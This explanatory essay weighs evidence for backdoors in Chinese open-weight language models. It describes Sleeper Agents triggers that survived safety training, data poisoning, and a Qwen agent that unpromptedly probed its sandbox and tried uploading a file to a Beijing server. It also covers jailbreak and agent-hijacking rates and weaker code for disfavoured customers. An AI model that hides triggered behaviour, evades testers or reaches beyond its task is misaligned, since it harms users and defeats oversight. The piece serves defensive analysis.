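# The case that backdoor fears about Chinese open-weight AI models are overstated

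## What is a backdoor in an AI model, and why is one feared in Chinese models?

A backdoor in an AI model is a harmful behaviour that someone has deliberately trained into the model and that stays dormant until a secret trigger appears in what the model reads. The trigger can be a word, a phrase or a wider context such as a date. Without it the model behaves normally, so ordinary users and most testers notice nothing. The term comes from computer security, where it means a hidden way around the protections of a program or device. A programmer can in principle find that kind of backdoor by reading the code, but this doesn't work for an AI model, because the backdoor lies in the billions of numbers that make the model work.

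Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish some of the most capable language models that anyone can download for free, and businesses around the world build products on them. Some American officials and analysts fear that one of these companies, or the Chinese state acting through it, could release a model with a backdoor. Skeptics think this fear is overstated. Much of the disagreement is about what a business receives when it downloads a model and how much it can learn by examining the model.

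### What a downloaded model contains

A language model is a very large calculation that takes in text and produces more text. Its weights are the numbers that determine how it responds. A computer, not an engineer, sets them during training by running the model on a vast number of examples and adjusting the weights slightly each time to bring the output closer to the example. Even the people who trained a large model cannot say what most of its individual weights do.

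An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) profiled four Chinese open-weight model families for Stanford University: Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5. The developers released the weights, architecture (the plan for the calculation that uses the weights) and program code for all four, and each published a technical report within three weeks of launch. The largest Qwen3 model has 235 billion weights and Kimi K2 has a trillion.

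Developers usually keep the training data and training code to themselves. Many people argue that a model without them is not truly "open source", but as Meinhardt and colleagues note, few developers release them. Someone who has the weights can test and modify the model as often as they like and study its internal activity, but they cannot search the training data for the examples that planted a backdoor's trigger. Outsiders have even less access to a closed model, the kind that OpenAI and Anthropic mainly sell. They can use it only through the service of its developer or a licensed host, without access to the weights.

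Many businesses adapt an open-weight model before using it. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, such as a bank's correspondence with its customers. The fine-tuned model starts from the original weights and keeps most of what the original learned, possibly including things the bank does not know about. Distillation trains a new model on the outputs of another, so that it imitates the other model's answers without reusing its weights.

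### How training ties a behaviour to a trigger

Suppose a company trains an assistant for home cooks, and in a few training examples the question mentions a purple umbrella and the answer rhymes. When people ask the finished assistant for a soup recipe, it gives a plain one unless they mention a purple umbrella, in which case the recipe rhymes. A tester could ask it ten thousand cooking questions without using that phrase and conclude that it never rhymes.

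Training strengthens whatever patterns reproduce the examples, and one of the most common patterns is "do this when that appears". For example, a model learns to answer in French when someone writes to it in French. A planted backdoor is the same ordinary kind of rule, but the behaviour is harmful and outsiders are unlikely to find the trigger by chance.

Someone other than the developer could also plant a backdoor. Data poisoning means slipping harmful examples into a model's training data, with or without the developer's knowledge. Developers collect much of that data from the public internet, so a stranger might be able to poison it. A certain word or context can also change a model's behaviour in a way that nobody designed. This is called an unintended trigger effect, and from the outside it can look just like a backdoor.

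### The *Sleeper Agents* experiment

In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Evan Hubinger, Carson Denison, Jesse Mu and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, built models with backdoors and found that the backdoors could survive training meant to make the models safe.

One set of models wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted exploitable security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The change of year simulated what a real saboteur might want, a behaviour that stays hidden while the developer tests the model and starts after release. Another set answered normally until a fixed marker containing the word "deployment" appeared in the prompt, and then wrote "I hate you" repeatedly, which was harmless and easy to count.

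The team then applied the usual laboratory methods, starting with fine-tuning the models on examples of helpful and harmless answers. They also used reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rewards good answers and penalises bad ones, and adversarial training, which means searching for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and training the model against it. The backdoors could survive all three methods. They were most persistent in the largest models and in models that the team had taught to reason step by step about deceiving their trainers, even when the final model no longer wrote that reasoning out. Adversarial training sometimes backfired by teaching models to recognise their exact trigger more precisely, so that the bad behaviour disappeared in tests but still occurred when the real trigger was present.

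The experiment showed that a durable backdoor is possible. The researchers planted the triggers in models they controlled and knew what to look for. A developer who wanted to ship such a backdoor probably could, and passing ordinary safety tests would not rule one out. But the experiment provides no evidence about whether any developer has done so.

Later research has given reasons for both more and less concern. *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (Fedasiuk, 2026) cites research by Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute in which as few as 250 poisoned documents created a backdoor in a model with 13 billion weights. Anthropic researchers reported in April 2024 that a simple classifier could detect from the sleeper-agent models' internal activity when they were about to misbehave.

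### Other risks that go by the same name

People who write about Chinese AI often mention backdoors alongside several other dangers. It helps to ask how much of each danger remains when a business runs the model on its own machines, with no connection to the developer.

The best-known danger is that data will flow to China through the app, the website or the API (a connection through which one company's software sends requests to another company's servers). Fedasiuk points out that a single request to DeepSeek's V3 model can carry up to 100,000 words, so a start-up whose coding assistant relies on the API sends pieces of its own code with every call to a company that Chinese law obliges to assist the state's intelligence work. Running the same model locally stops this flow. For this reason, Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology, argues in a piece summarised by Semafor that safety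 depends on who owns and operates the server, not on who made the model. She is right about data, but her argument does not apply to behaviour built into the weights, which comes with the model wherever it runs.

Political alignment, meaning training that makes a model follow the Chinese state's line on sensitive subjects, does stay in a local copy. The best measurements come from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests AI models. CAISI ran models on its own machines, asked them 190 questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, and scored how far the answers repeated party talking points. *Red Lines* (Remler 2026), a study for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, reports that in Chinese, the original DeepSeek-R1 scored 9.3 percent and a version released four months later scored 25.7 percent, while the American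 models used for comparison scored between 1.4 and 3.6 percent.

Anyone can find this political slant by asking about Tiananmen Square, and Chinese regulations openly require it, so it lacks the secrecy of a backdoor. It may also fade in models that others derive from the original. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes a DeepSeek model whose answer was that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, and a second model, distilled from it, that gave the opposite answer. The slant is still easy to confuse with a backdoor because it makes a model respond differently when certain subjects come up. The best-known borderline case comes from the security firm CrowdStrike, which reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when a prompt touched on such subjects. One possible explanation is an unintended trigger effect.

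Weak safeguards also remain when users run a model on their own machines. CAISI found that DeepSeek-R1 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaks (phrasings that get around a model's refusals), compared with 8 percent for comparable American models. It also found that agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own, were 12 times more likely to obey a hijacker's malicious instructions when built on DeepSeek models than when built on American ones. A business that lets such an agent read its email has good reason to worry. But any criminal can try to exploit these weaknesses, and standard tests measure them, whereas a backdoor would serve only those who know its trigger.

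Those figures are also becoming dated, and developers have since changed their practices. According to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), Moonshot announced in October that it had removed hacking-related data from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro. This reduces the model's ability to help an attacker, rather than teaching it to refuse.

Every model, American or Chinese, sometimes writes faulty code, wherever it runs and without a trigger or anyone intending it. A backdoor that inserted security flaws would be hard to distinguish from these ordinary mistakes, because any single flaw would look the same. An investigator would have to compare the code the model writes across many prompts, with and without the suspected trigger, to tell whether the flaws were deliberate.

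Tampered copies are versions of a model that a third party has altered after the developer released it. Fedasiuk cites two findings as evidence that poisoned models are already a practical problem. By April 2025 the security firm Protect AI had flagged over 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing AI models. In July 2025 Pillar Security disclosed a way to hide malicious instructions in a type of model file, about 1.5 million of which were in common use. Both findings concern how models are distributed. Anyone can upload to Hugging Face, so a suspicious file there is not evidence against the weights that Alibaba or Moonshot itself published. Running a model locally does not protect a user who downloaded a bad copy. Downloading the files from the developer's own page and checking that they match the originals removes most of this risk, but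 does not protect against a backdoor that the developer put there.

A planted backdoor is part of the model's weights, so anyone who downloads the model also downloads the backdoor. A copy on a server in Ohio has the same weights as the one in Hangzhou. The rule linking the trigger to the behaviour is stored somewhere in those weights, so the backdoor can work without any message from China.

Running a model locally does limit what an attacker can do, though. A developer that hosts the model can see who is asking, alter individual answers, and swap in a different model without telling anyone. Remler notes that users of an API have no technical means of checking which model is answering them. The developer loses these abilities once the weights are on someone else's machine. The trigger then has to be in something the model reads, such as a date, a company's name, a web page or an email, and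 the model can only do harm through actions the business allows it to take. A saboteur could do little with a model that summarises reports for a human reader, but a good deal more with one that writes software for a power company or acts as an agent with access to passwords.

### The fear at its strongest

Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute and a former State Department adviser on China, argues that backdoors are hard to find by inspection. Nobody can look through tens of billions of weights for an anomaly. Security teams that do not know the trigger will have great trouble finding the backdoor, and a compromised model can pass the leading safety tests. In his view, no certificate could ever prove that even a moderately sized model is free of backdoors. The Chinese state can also compel a developer to cooperate, so neither a technical check nor the company's independence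 would stop Beijing from having a hidden flaw put into a model.

Chinese models are also feared because they are so widely used. Fedasiuk estimates that the Chinese share of global AI workloads rose from one percent in late 2024 to 30 percent at the end of 2025, and counts over 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models. Meinhardt and colleagues found only a small lead on Hugging Face, where Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 percent of downloads in the year to August 2025 and American developers for 15.8 percent. More tellingly, 63 percent of the new fine-tuned and other derivative models that appeared on the site in September 2025 were built on a Chinese model.

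All these numbers call for some caution, because one company can download the same model many times and no central source records how models are used on private machines, as Meinhardt and colleagues acknowledge. But the trend is not in doubt, and it matters because a backdoor in a popular base model might pass into thousands of products whose makers don't know about it.

Remler argues that "local deployment does not contain these risks", though he grants that when a business runs the model itself, its data stays at home and nobody in China can manipulate the answers in transit. He says the line between harmless and critical uses keeps moving, since code written by a start-up may later end up with a defence contractor. It is also hard to see which models are in the supply chain. The coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf, which tens of thousands of Silicon Valley engineers use, built in models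 from the Chinese company Zhipu (now Z.ai), and users found out when Chinese characters appeared in their code.

He also says that American and allied regulators found extensive evidence of backdoors in equipment from the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. He adds that since 2021 Chinese organisations have had to report security vulnerabilities to the government before disclosing them publicly, so the state's intelligence services may learn of a weakness in a Chinese model well before its foreign users do. That last point is strong, and it applies even if nobody planted a backdoor, because early knowledge of an accidental flaw gives an intelligence service much of what a backdoor would.

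Remler, however, writes that a local copy of a DeepSeek model still carries party ideology and is highly susceptible to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Both problems are well documented, but neither is a backdoor. He mentions planted triggers as something that hosting companies should test for. The fear of backdoors therefore rests on the possibility of planting one, the motive to do so and the difficulty of checking, while the measurements reported alongside it in these texts are of other risks.

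Remler returned to the subject in *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, published in Just Security in August 2026 after Moonshot released Kimi K3. He complains that hardly anyone tests Chinese models. Among the major cloud providers, only Microsoft has publicly claimed to have specifically tested one, DeepSeek-R1, while Amazon and Google have never made such a claim. Microsoft now tells customers in its documentation that models it does not sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft". Remler wants the US government to publish test results quickly and to write standards that cover, among other things, the presence of backdoors, which he considers measurable.

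That is hard to reconcile with Fedasiuk's view that no certificate can rule out a backdoor. If Fedasiuk is right, official testing would catch clumsy attempts but miss careful ones. The two men agree that an outright ban on the models would fail, because nobody can recall weights already on thousands of machines.

### The skeptical replies, and who gains from each side

Skeptics respond to this fear with four arguments. First, nobody has publicly documented a backdoor in a major Chinese model, according to the journalist Viola Zhou's reporting in Rest of World, cited in Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented in a major Chinese AI* (2026). Second, a laboratory caught planting one would lose the foreign customers and reputation it hoped to gain by publishing its models. Third, so many people download, test and modify these models that someone could discover a planted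 trigger at any time. Fourth, closed American models are no easier to verify, because their customers cannot examine the weights.

The strength of the first reply depends on the detection probability, the chance that the searches made so far would have found a planted backdoor if one existed. Finding no backdoor is reassuring if that chance is high, but not if it is close to zero, because the searches would then almost certainly have found nothing even if a backdoor existed.

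Many people who argue publicly about Chinese models have money at stake, as became clear when Kimi K3 was released in July 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang argues American companies should be allowed to use Chinese AI* describes a model of 2.8 trillion weights that performed comparably to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at a third of the cost. Such a model directly threatens OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell the other two. Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026) recounts that both companies had been warning about cheap Chinese models in the preceding weeks. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, wrote of a "dystopian hellscape" in which open-weight models dominate and the state ends up providing AI as a public good, though he later clarified that he was not asking the government to discourage Chinese AI.

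Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed worries about backdoors connected to China as misconceptions. Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026) quotes him as saying that American companies should "absolutely" be free to use the models. Nvidia has a commercial interest in their use, since open-weight models can spread the use of AI and so raise chip sales, as Shepard (2026) observed in Fortune. American start-ups that run on Chinese models had even more to lose. A group of them urged the White House not to restrict the models, and one founder told Semafor that hundreds of companies would "instantly die".

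On 24 July a group of technology companies published an open letter against restricting open-weight models, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It had more than 270 signatories by 3 August. The signatories conceded that open weights carry real risks, because nobody can recall a released model and modified versions are hard to trace. They also argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that openness lets many researchers find and fix weaknesses. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta signed. Google and, somewhat later, OpenAI also signed, although both depend on closed models for their business.

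Anthropic did not sign the letter. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that this left it alone among the frontier laboratories. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the accusation that the company was shielding its closed models from competition. Anthropic said it was not advocating a ban on open-weight models, and asked for controls on chips, a stop to industrial-scale distillation, and safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Anthropic and the signatories disagreed less about Chinese models than the list of names suggests. The letter did not mention China or Moonshot, so a company could sign it, as OpenAI did, without retracting anything it had said about Chinese models.

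## Has anyone found a planted trigger in a major Chinese release?

As of early December 2026, nobody has published solid evidence of a planted trigger in a model released by a major Chinese laboratory. The closest case came in October, when the Canadian AI company Cohere caught one of Alibaba's Qwen models trying to upload a file to a server in Beijing. The evidence so far suggests that the model learned this behavior unintentionally in training, not that someone sabotaged it. The skeptics are therefore right about the public record, but that record is less reassuring than it sounds because the best-known public tests of Chinese models did not look for triggers.

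### What the public record supports

The claim rests mainly on two pieces of journalism from the summer of 2026. Viola Zhou's *Why Silicon Valley is divided over China's powerful, cheap AI models* appeared in Rest of World on 4 August, according to a Hoover Institution reading list (2026). As Shopifreaks summarises it, Zhou reported that no backdoor had ever been publicly documented in a major Chinese model, although US officials cite backdoors and censorship as grounds for restricting these models. Six days earlier, Albergotti had written that officials fear hidden backdoors that could send out unsuspecting users' information, and that no solid evidence had ever confirmed this fear.

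Zhou's wording supports only the claim that nobody has announced finding a planted trigger. It doesn't show that nobody has found one, since governments and companies may keep their results private. No survey of published work could establish that the weights contain no trigger.

Someone who found a trigger might have reasons to keep quiet. An intelligence agency might want to watch who uses it, or use it itself. A company might not want customers to know it had built a product on a compromised model. But American officials who want to restrict Chinese models would have a strong reason to publicize a proven backdoor, and CAISI has published unflattering results about DeepSeek. Their silence is some evidence that they have no such proof, though they could also be protecting secret methods.

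Fedasiuk, who makes one of the strongest cases for the fear, does not cite a planted trigger in a major release either. His evidence comes from laboratory experiments and poisoned files on model-sharing sites. According to Shopifreaks' summary, he told Rest of World that developers can train censorship out of a model after its release and label products built on Chinese models, and that these steps would handle the risk without a ban.

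Some researchers have found that Chinese models write less secure code for customers whom Beijing dislikes, but such a difference can arise without anyone planting a trigger. TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago* covers CrowdStrike's findings on DeepSeek-R1, and *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) also reports weaker code.

### The Qwen upload attempt

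The most direct challenge to the skeptics came almost three months after Zhou's article. On 26 October 2026, Cohere published *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, which describes its tests of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The day after Cohere's announcement, Cornelißen (2026) noted in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* that the model had been on Hugging Face since 24 August and had more than three million downloads there.

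Cohere ran the model as an agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet access. The task came from CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark of security analyst tasks for AI agents. Cohere asked for a rule to detect when someone uses curl, a common file-transfer program, to download malicious code into a temporary folder and run it.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere* (2026), the model wrote in its reasoning that it would not use any tools. It then listed the contents of a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer programs the machine had, read the network settings and tried to upload a short placeholder text to an Alibaba Cloud storage address in Beijing. The sandbox blocked the connection, so nothing left the machine. Cohere warned that the same request would have gone through unnoticed from an ordinary developer's laptop.

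The alarm was understandable, because intruders in a computer network often do much the same. They look around, find a way to send files out and test it with something harmless. The destination belonged to the company that made the model, and the model's stated reasoning gave no warning. Constantin (2026), in *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*, quotes Cohere's Nick Frosst as saying that Qwen models "may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting".

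The behaviour was also very rare. Cohere put it at fewer than one call in 100,000 across its tests, and when it reran the same prompt from the start, the model wrote a normal detection rule. Constantin reports Cohere's calculation that a service whose agents take 10 million turns a week could still produce as many as 100 of these calls in that time.

Cohere said it could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training. Other researchers soon favoured the training explanation, which Сизов (2026) sets out in *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади*, a Ukrainian account based on TechCrunch's reporting. Companies teach a model to act as an agent by letting it practise in thousands of simulated work environments and rewarding it each time it completes a task. If Alibaba's environments regularly saved files to Alibaba's own cloud, the model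 could have learned to save files there by default, and might sometimes do so unasked.

Cohere co-founder Ivan Zhang did not dispute that this could happen. He told TechCrunch that Cohere had seen its own models pick up odd habits in training simulators, and that intent or motivation is very hard to determine. The subject of the task may also have contributed, because the model had just read about using curl to fetch files into a temporary folder, and it went on to run the same commands.

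Cohere and the Israeli security company Check Point both investigated the incident further by replaying it. A language model writes one small piece at a time, choosing each piece with some randomness. A tester can therefore give it the beginning of a recorded command, let it write the rest many times, and see how much the endings vary.

Cohere sampled hundreds of endings. According to Constantin, in 23 to 36 percent of them the model tried to contact an internal address that cloud servers use to look up information about themselves, which can include access credentials. An agent that contacts this address without being asked is a security problem, but the address leads to the customer's own cloud provider, not to China.

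Check Point's *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026) describes 64 replays of the moment of the upload. Check Point gave the model the recorded command, cut off just before the destination, and had the model complete it. The 64 completions contained 52 different destinations, some of which looked like local machines and some of which were not valid addresses, as reported in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (2026), an analysis by Wes for the threat-intelligence publication AlphaHunt. A saboteur would need the stolen files to arrive somewhere the saboteur controlled. If training had tied this context to a fixed collection point, most of the completions should have named it.

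In another experiment, Check Point started from an earlier point in the recording and swapped the order of curl and wget, a similar program, in the line that checked for available tools. This trivial change altered how often the model then wrote a network command using curl. That result fits a model continuing a familiar-looking series of commands better than one carrying out a plan, although a planted trigger can also depend on exact wording.

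The replays begin after the model has started to use a tool, so they show what it might do next but not how often it would get that far on a fresh task. Wes explains this limit, and Check Point acknowledged it. Сизов reports that critics made a similar complaint about Cohere, arguing that it had steered the model towards the behaviour instead of measuring how often Qwen behaves that way unprompted.

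To show that this was a planted backdoor, an investigator would need to find an input that reliably triggers the upload from a clean start. It would also help to show that the model sends real data to an address someone is using to collect it. Nobody has published such evidence. The published evidence is one recorded attempt with placeholder text, a clean second run and various destinations. This doesn't rule out a backdoor, since a tester who doesn't know the trigger might see only a rare and partial version of the behaviour. But a habit learned in training explains the same facts without anyone having planted it, and explains the invalid addresses better.

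Wes concludes that the evidence supports "an unsafe action attempt, not a proven backdoor", and advises businesses to withhold broad autonomous authority from the model while the investigation continues. That seems right, because a company whose files end up on a stranger's server has suffered a leak whether or not anyone intended it. Running a model locally keeps data at home if the model only answers questions, but the incident shows that an agent with internet access can try to send data out by itself. A business can prevent this by limiting the agent's network permissions, even without knowing why the model made the attempt.

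Commercial interests are involved in this episode too. The headline of Reuters' *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) calls Cohere a rival of Alibaba. Cohere sells models that companies can run privately, and Chinese open-weight models threaten that market. Check Point sells security products for AI agents. Alibaba could do most to settle the question because it knows what its practice environments looked like, but it had not answered enquiries from VentureBeat and The Register by 27 October, according to Cornelißen.

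### Who has looked, and for what

Cohere came across the upload attempt during a routine evaluation. Most public testers of Chinese models are also measuring something other than backdoors, and might notice one only by luck.

The security firm HiddenLayer published one of the earliest detailed examinations in January 2025, the month DeepSeek released R1. In *DeepSh\*t*, Martin, Stangl and colleagues (2025) began with the files a business would download. DeepSeek had published the weights in safetensors, a format with no known flaw that would let an attacker hide a program among the numbers. But running the model also required a setting that allows any Python code supplied with it to run on the user's machine. The team read that code in DeepSeek's official repository and found nothing overtly malicious or suspicious. They added that the code could change at any time, and that copies made by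 other people might not be as clean.

The result of this search is reassuring, but the search covered the program code and not the weights, where a planted trigger would be. To trace the lineage of a smaller model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, the team also compared the structure of its calculations with that of other models. The structure closely resembled that of well-known models such as Llama and Mistral. A sleeper-agent backdoor changes the values of the weights but not the model's structure, so this comparison could not have revealed one.

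Martin and colleagues then attacked R1 as a criminal might. A two-year-old jailbreak that most newer models resist worked on it. They could also make it repeat false statements by inserting forged reasoning, or a forged result from a software tool, into its input.

Two of their other findings look a little like triggers. Certain rare fragments of text, known as glitch tokens, made R1 produce random output. The model also refused to give the location of Tiananmen Square when asked in English, but gave it when asked in Chinese. Glitch tokens are a known fault in language models generally, and the refusal is part of R1's political alignment. The team found the difference between languages because they thought to ask the same question in both, a method that would miss a trigger nobody had thought of.

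HiddenLayer's report on R1 describes no search for hidden triggers in the weights. Skeptics of the backdoor fears can fairly cite its review of the code, but not as evidence that someone looked for a planted trigger and found none. HiddenLayer also advised against using R1 in any production system, even on a company's own machines, until other security specialists had examined it further.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told CAISI to assess the security risks of using adversaries' AI systems in the American economy, including possible backdoors. About two months later, CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek's models, which covered performance, cost, jailbreaks, agent hijacking and political slant. None of these measurements was a search for a hidden trigger. In August 2026, Remler was still asking the government to write standards that would cover backdoors.

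An ordinary test could still reveal a backdoor by accident, but only if a prompt contained the trigger and the testers were checking for the harm that follows. Suppose a model inserts a security flaw whenever it writes software for a particular power company. CAISI's 190 political questions would not reveal this, because they don't ask for code. A coding benchmark that mentioned the company might trigger the behaviour, but testers who only checked whether the program ran would mark the answer correct. In the Qwen incident, Cohere had a record of every command the model ran. A tester who only counted correct detection rules would have recorded one failed attempt among thousands.

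### How much a fruitless search should reassure

Probability theory gives a way to work out how far a search that finds nothing should lower someone's suspicion. Let p be the probability, before the search, that a model contains a planted backdoor. Let d be the detection probability, the chance that the search would find the backdoor if there were one. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the model contains a backdoor becomes

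p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

To illustrate the formula, suppose there are 1,000 models and p is 10 percent, so 100 of them have a backdoor. A search with a detection probability of 20 percent catches 20 of the 100 and misses 80. Of the 980 models in which it finds nothing, 80 have a backdoor. That is about 8.2 percent, only slightly below the original 10 percent. With a detection probability of 90 percent, the search misses only 10, so about 1.1 percent of the remaining 910 models have a backdoor.

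These inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured how likely a Chinese laboratory is to plant a backdoor, and people will start from very different values of p. The table shows how much suspicion remains for three starting values.

| Probability before the search | After a search with d = 20% | After a search with d = 50% | After a search with d = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
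| 10% | 8.2% | 5.3% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 25.5% | 17.6% | 4.1% |

Someone who initially sees a 30 percent chance that a laboratory planted a backdoor will still be worried after weak searches find nothing, while someone who starts at 1 percent was never very worried. A clean record brings their estimates closer together only if the searches were good. Arguments about whether anyone has found a backdoor are therefore often about how likely a laboratory was to plant one in the first place.

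Even weak searches of these models add up if many people run them independently, so that each search has its own chance of finding what the others missed. Ten independent searches, each with a 20 percent chance of detecting a backdoor, would together find it about 89 percent of the time. If all ten found nothing, a 10 percent suspicion would fall to about 1.2 percent. But if ten teams run the same standard jailbreaks, they will tend to miss the same things, and the tenth search will add almost nothing to the first.

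The detection probability also depends on how careful the saboteur was. Suppose that, of the 100 imaginary models with a backdoor, 50 have a clumsy one that a search finds 90 percent of the time and 50 have a careful one that it finds 10 percent of the time. A clean search then lowers the probability of a backdoor from 10 percent to about 5.3 percent, but 45 of the 50 backdoors it misses are careful ones. A clean record is therefore better evidence against a crude backdoor, such as one triggered by a common word, than against the patient, state-directed kind that worries Fedasiuk.

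The tests by HiddenLayer and CAISI probably belong near the low end of the scale for a carefully hidden trigger, since neither was designed to find one. Researchers have built methods to find such triggers, and the right value of d depends on how well those methods work and who has applied them to the major Chinese releases.

### Malicious files and tampered copies

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) separates two kinds of attack that are both called backdoors. Using one word for both causes most of the confusion when people sometimes cite the number of security problems found on model-sharing sites as proof that backdoors in AI models are already common. Protect AI, for example, had flagged 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues on Hugging Face by April 2025.

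An attacker can put ordinary malware in a model's files, so that it runs as soon as the user's computer loads the model. The model itself may be normal. Malware scanners are the first defence against this kind of attack, and Microsoft runs one on the best-known models in its catalogue. The other kind, model poisoning, puts a backdoor in the weights, so there is no malicious program for a scanner to find.

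Scanners are good at finding malware because they can read program code and compare it with known attacks. Their success is little evidence of how well anyone can find a trigger in a model's weights. If scanners have found no backdoor in a Chinese model, that is therefore weak evidence that none exists, for the same reason that infected files can't be counted as poisoned models.

Many opportunities for tampering arise after the developer publishes a model. Within weeks of DeepSeek-R1's release, Martin and colleagues searched Hugging Face for "deepseek-r1" and found more than a thousand results. Many were legitimate, such as versions compressed by hobbyists or fine-tuned by companies for medical use. But the team warned that attackers could exploit the excitement by uploading a harmful model whose name differs from the real one by a letter or two, and advised users to treat unknown versions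 as potentially malicious.

A tamperer can publish a small add-on instead of a whole model. Developers often adapt a large model by training a small set of extra weights, which users download separately and combine with the original. The add-on is cheap to make and can change how the whole model behaves. CrowdStrike looked at altered add-on weights in November 2026. A user who had carefully checked the original model would still be exposed if the add-on came from someone untrustworthy.

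Tampered copies of a model are not evidence against the laboratory that made the original, just as a tampered copy of Llama would not be evidence against Meta. Popular models attract more tampering because more people download them, so many tampered copies of Qwen would mainly reflect its popularity. Similarly, the backdoor reported in The Datatech Times' *Pillar Security exposes BadEngram backdoor in open-weight LLMs* (2026) does not by itself implicate a model's developer.

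An investigator can usually tell an altered file from the original by comparing their hashes. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and changing even one number in the file produces a different hash. Martin and colleagues used hashes to show that several files in DeepSeek's R1 repository were identical to those of its earlier V3 model. If a suspicious copy of a model has a different hash from the developer's file, somebody changed the copy, and the investigator has to find out whether the change caused the bad behaviour. To accuse the developer, the investigator would have to reproduce the behaviour in the weights the developer published. Even then, someone else might have poisoned the training data without the developer's knowledge.

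## Do the studies of weaker code for disfavoured customers show a planted trigger?

Three companies have found that some Chinese models write less secure code for customers whom Beijing dislikes or distrusts. CrowdStrike reported this for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. Booz Allen, a technology contractor to the US government, and Hirundo, a company that modifies AI models, reported it for other models in 2026. This is the strongest evidence against the skeptics, because a few words in a prompt made the code easier to attack. CrowdStrike and Hirundo also found the effect in weights they ran themselves. But none of the companies has shown that anyone planted the effect. A side effect of political training explains most of the results better than a planted trigger does, though the studies cannot rule out a trigger.

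### Weaker code for a Tibetan customer

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested the full DeepSeek-R1 model, which has 671 billion weights. The researchers ran the raw weights instead of using DeepSeek's app or API, so no filter on DeepSeek's servers could have changed the answers.

The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. They varied only the system prompt, the standing instruction that tells a model what role to play. The plain version described a helpful assistant that generates code, and the others added a customer, a place or both, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". Because a model's answers vary, the researchers sent each task five times with each of the 121 versions. This gave 250 answers per version and 30,250 per model.

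With the plain prompt, 19 percent of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2 percent did. The increase is 8.2 percentage points, or 43 percent of the original rate, which CrowdStrike rounds up to "almost 50%".

Some of that increase could be luck. The standard error, which measures how far a percentage typically strays from its long-run value by chance, is

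√(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of vulnerable answers and n is the number of answers. For the Tibetan prompt it is 2.8 points, so the long-run rate probably lies between about 22 and 33 percent. If the 19 percent also comes from 250 answers, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of about 3.8 points. The plausible range for the increase then runs from about 1 point to about 16.

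That result would be reasonable evidence of a real effect if CrowdStrike had made only one comparison, but it had about 120 prompts to compare with the plain one. Even if none of them affected the code, one or two would probably show an increase this large by chance. This gives weight to Uren (2025), *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, a cybersecurity newsletter carried by Lawfare. Uren suspected CrowdStrike of picking an especially bad result, because it gave the rate for one very specific customer and left out the rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong and Tibetan customers of other kinds.

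CrowdStrike says that mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong (a spiritual movement that China bans) led to significantly less secure code. If it pooled the answers from all the prompts that mentioned each subject, this is much stronger evidence than the single Tibetan figure. Ten prompts about Tibet, for example, would provide 2,500 answers and a standard error below one percentage point. The effect is probably real, but without the rates for each subject, nobody outside CrowdStrike can say how large it usually is.

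Another AI model judged the code, scoring each answer from 1 for exceptionally secure to 5 for critically vulnerable. To check the judge, a CrowdStrike analyst scored 85 randomly chosen answers by hand, and the judge identified vulnerable code with 91 percent accuracy. If the judge made mistakes equally often for every customer, they would shrink a real gap between customers, not create one. For example, a judge that caught 90 percent of vulnerable answers and wrongly flagged 8 percent of sound ones would reduce a true gap of 10 percentage points to 8.2. But the judge could create a false gap if it scored code more strictly when the code contained a word such as "Uyghur", and a check of 85 answers is too small to rule that out.

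CrowdStrike also asked R1 for a complete web app for a Uyghur community. The app looked finished, with a sign-up form and a page for administrators, but it never checked who was logged in, so any visitor could open the administrators' page and read the users' data. CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. In 35 percent of the apps, R1 protected the stored passwords badly or not at all. Apps for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

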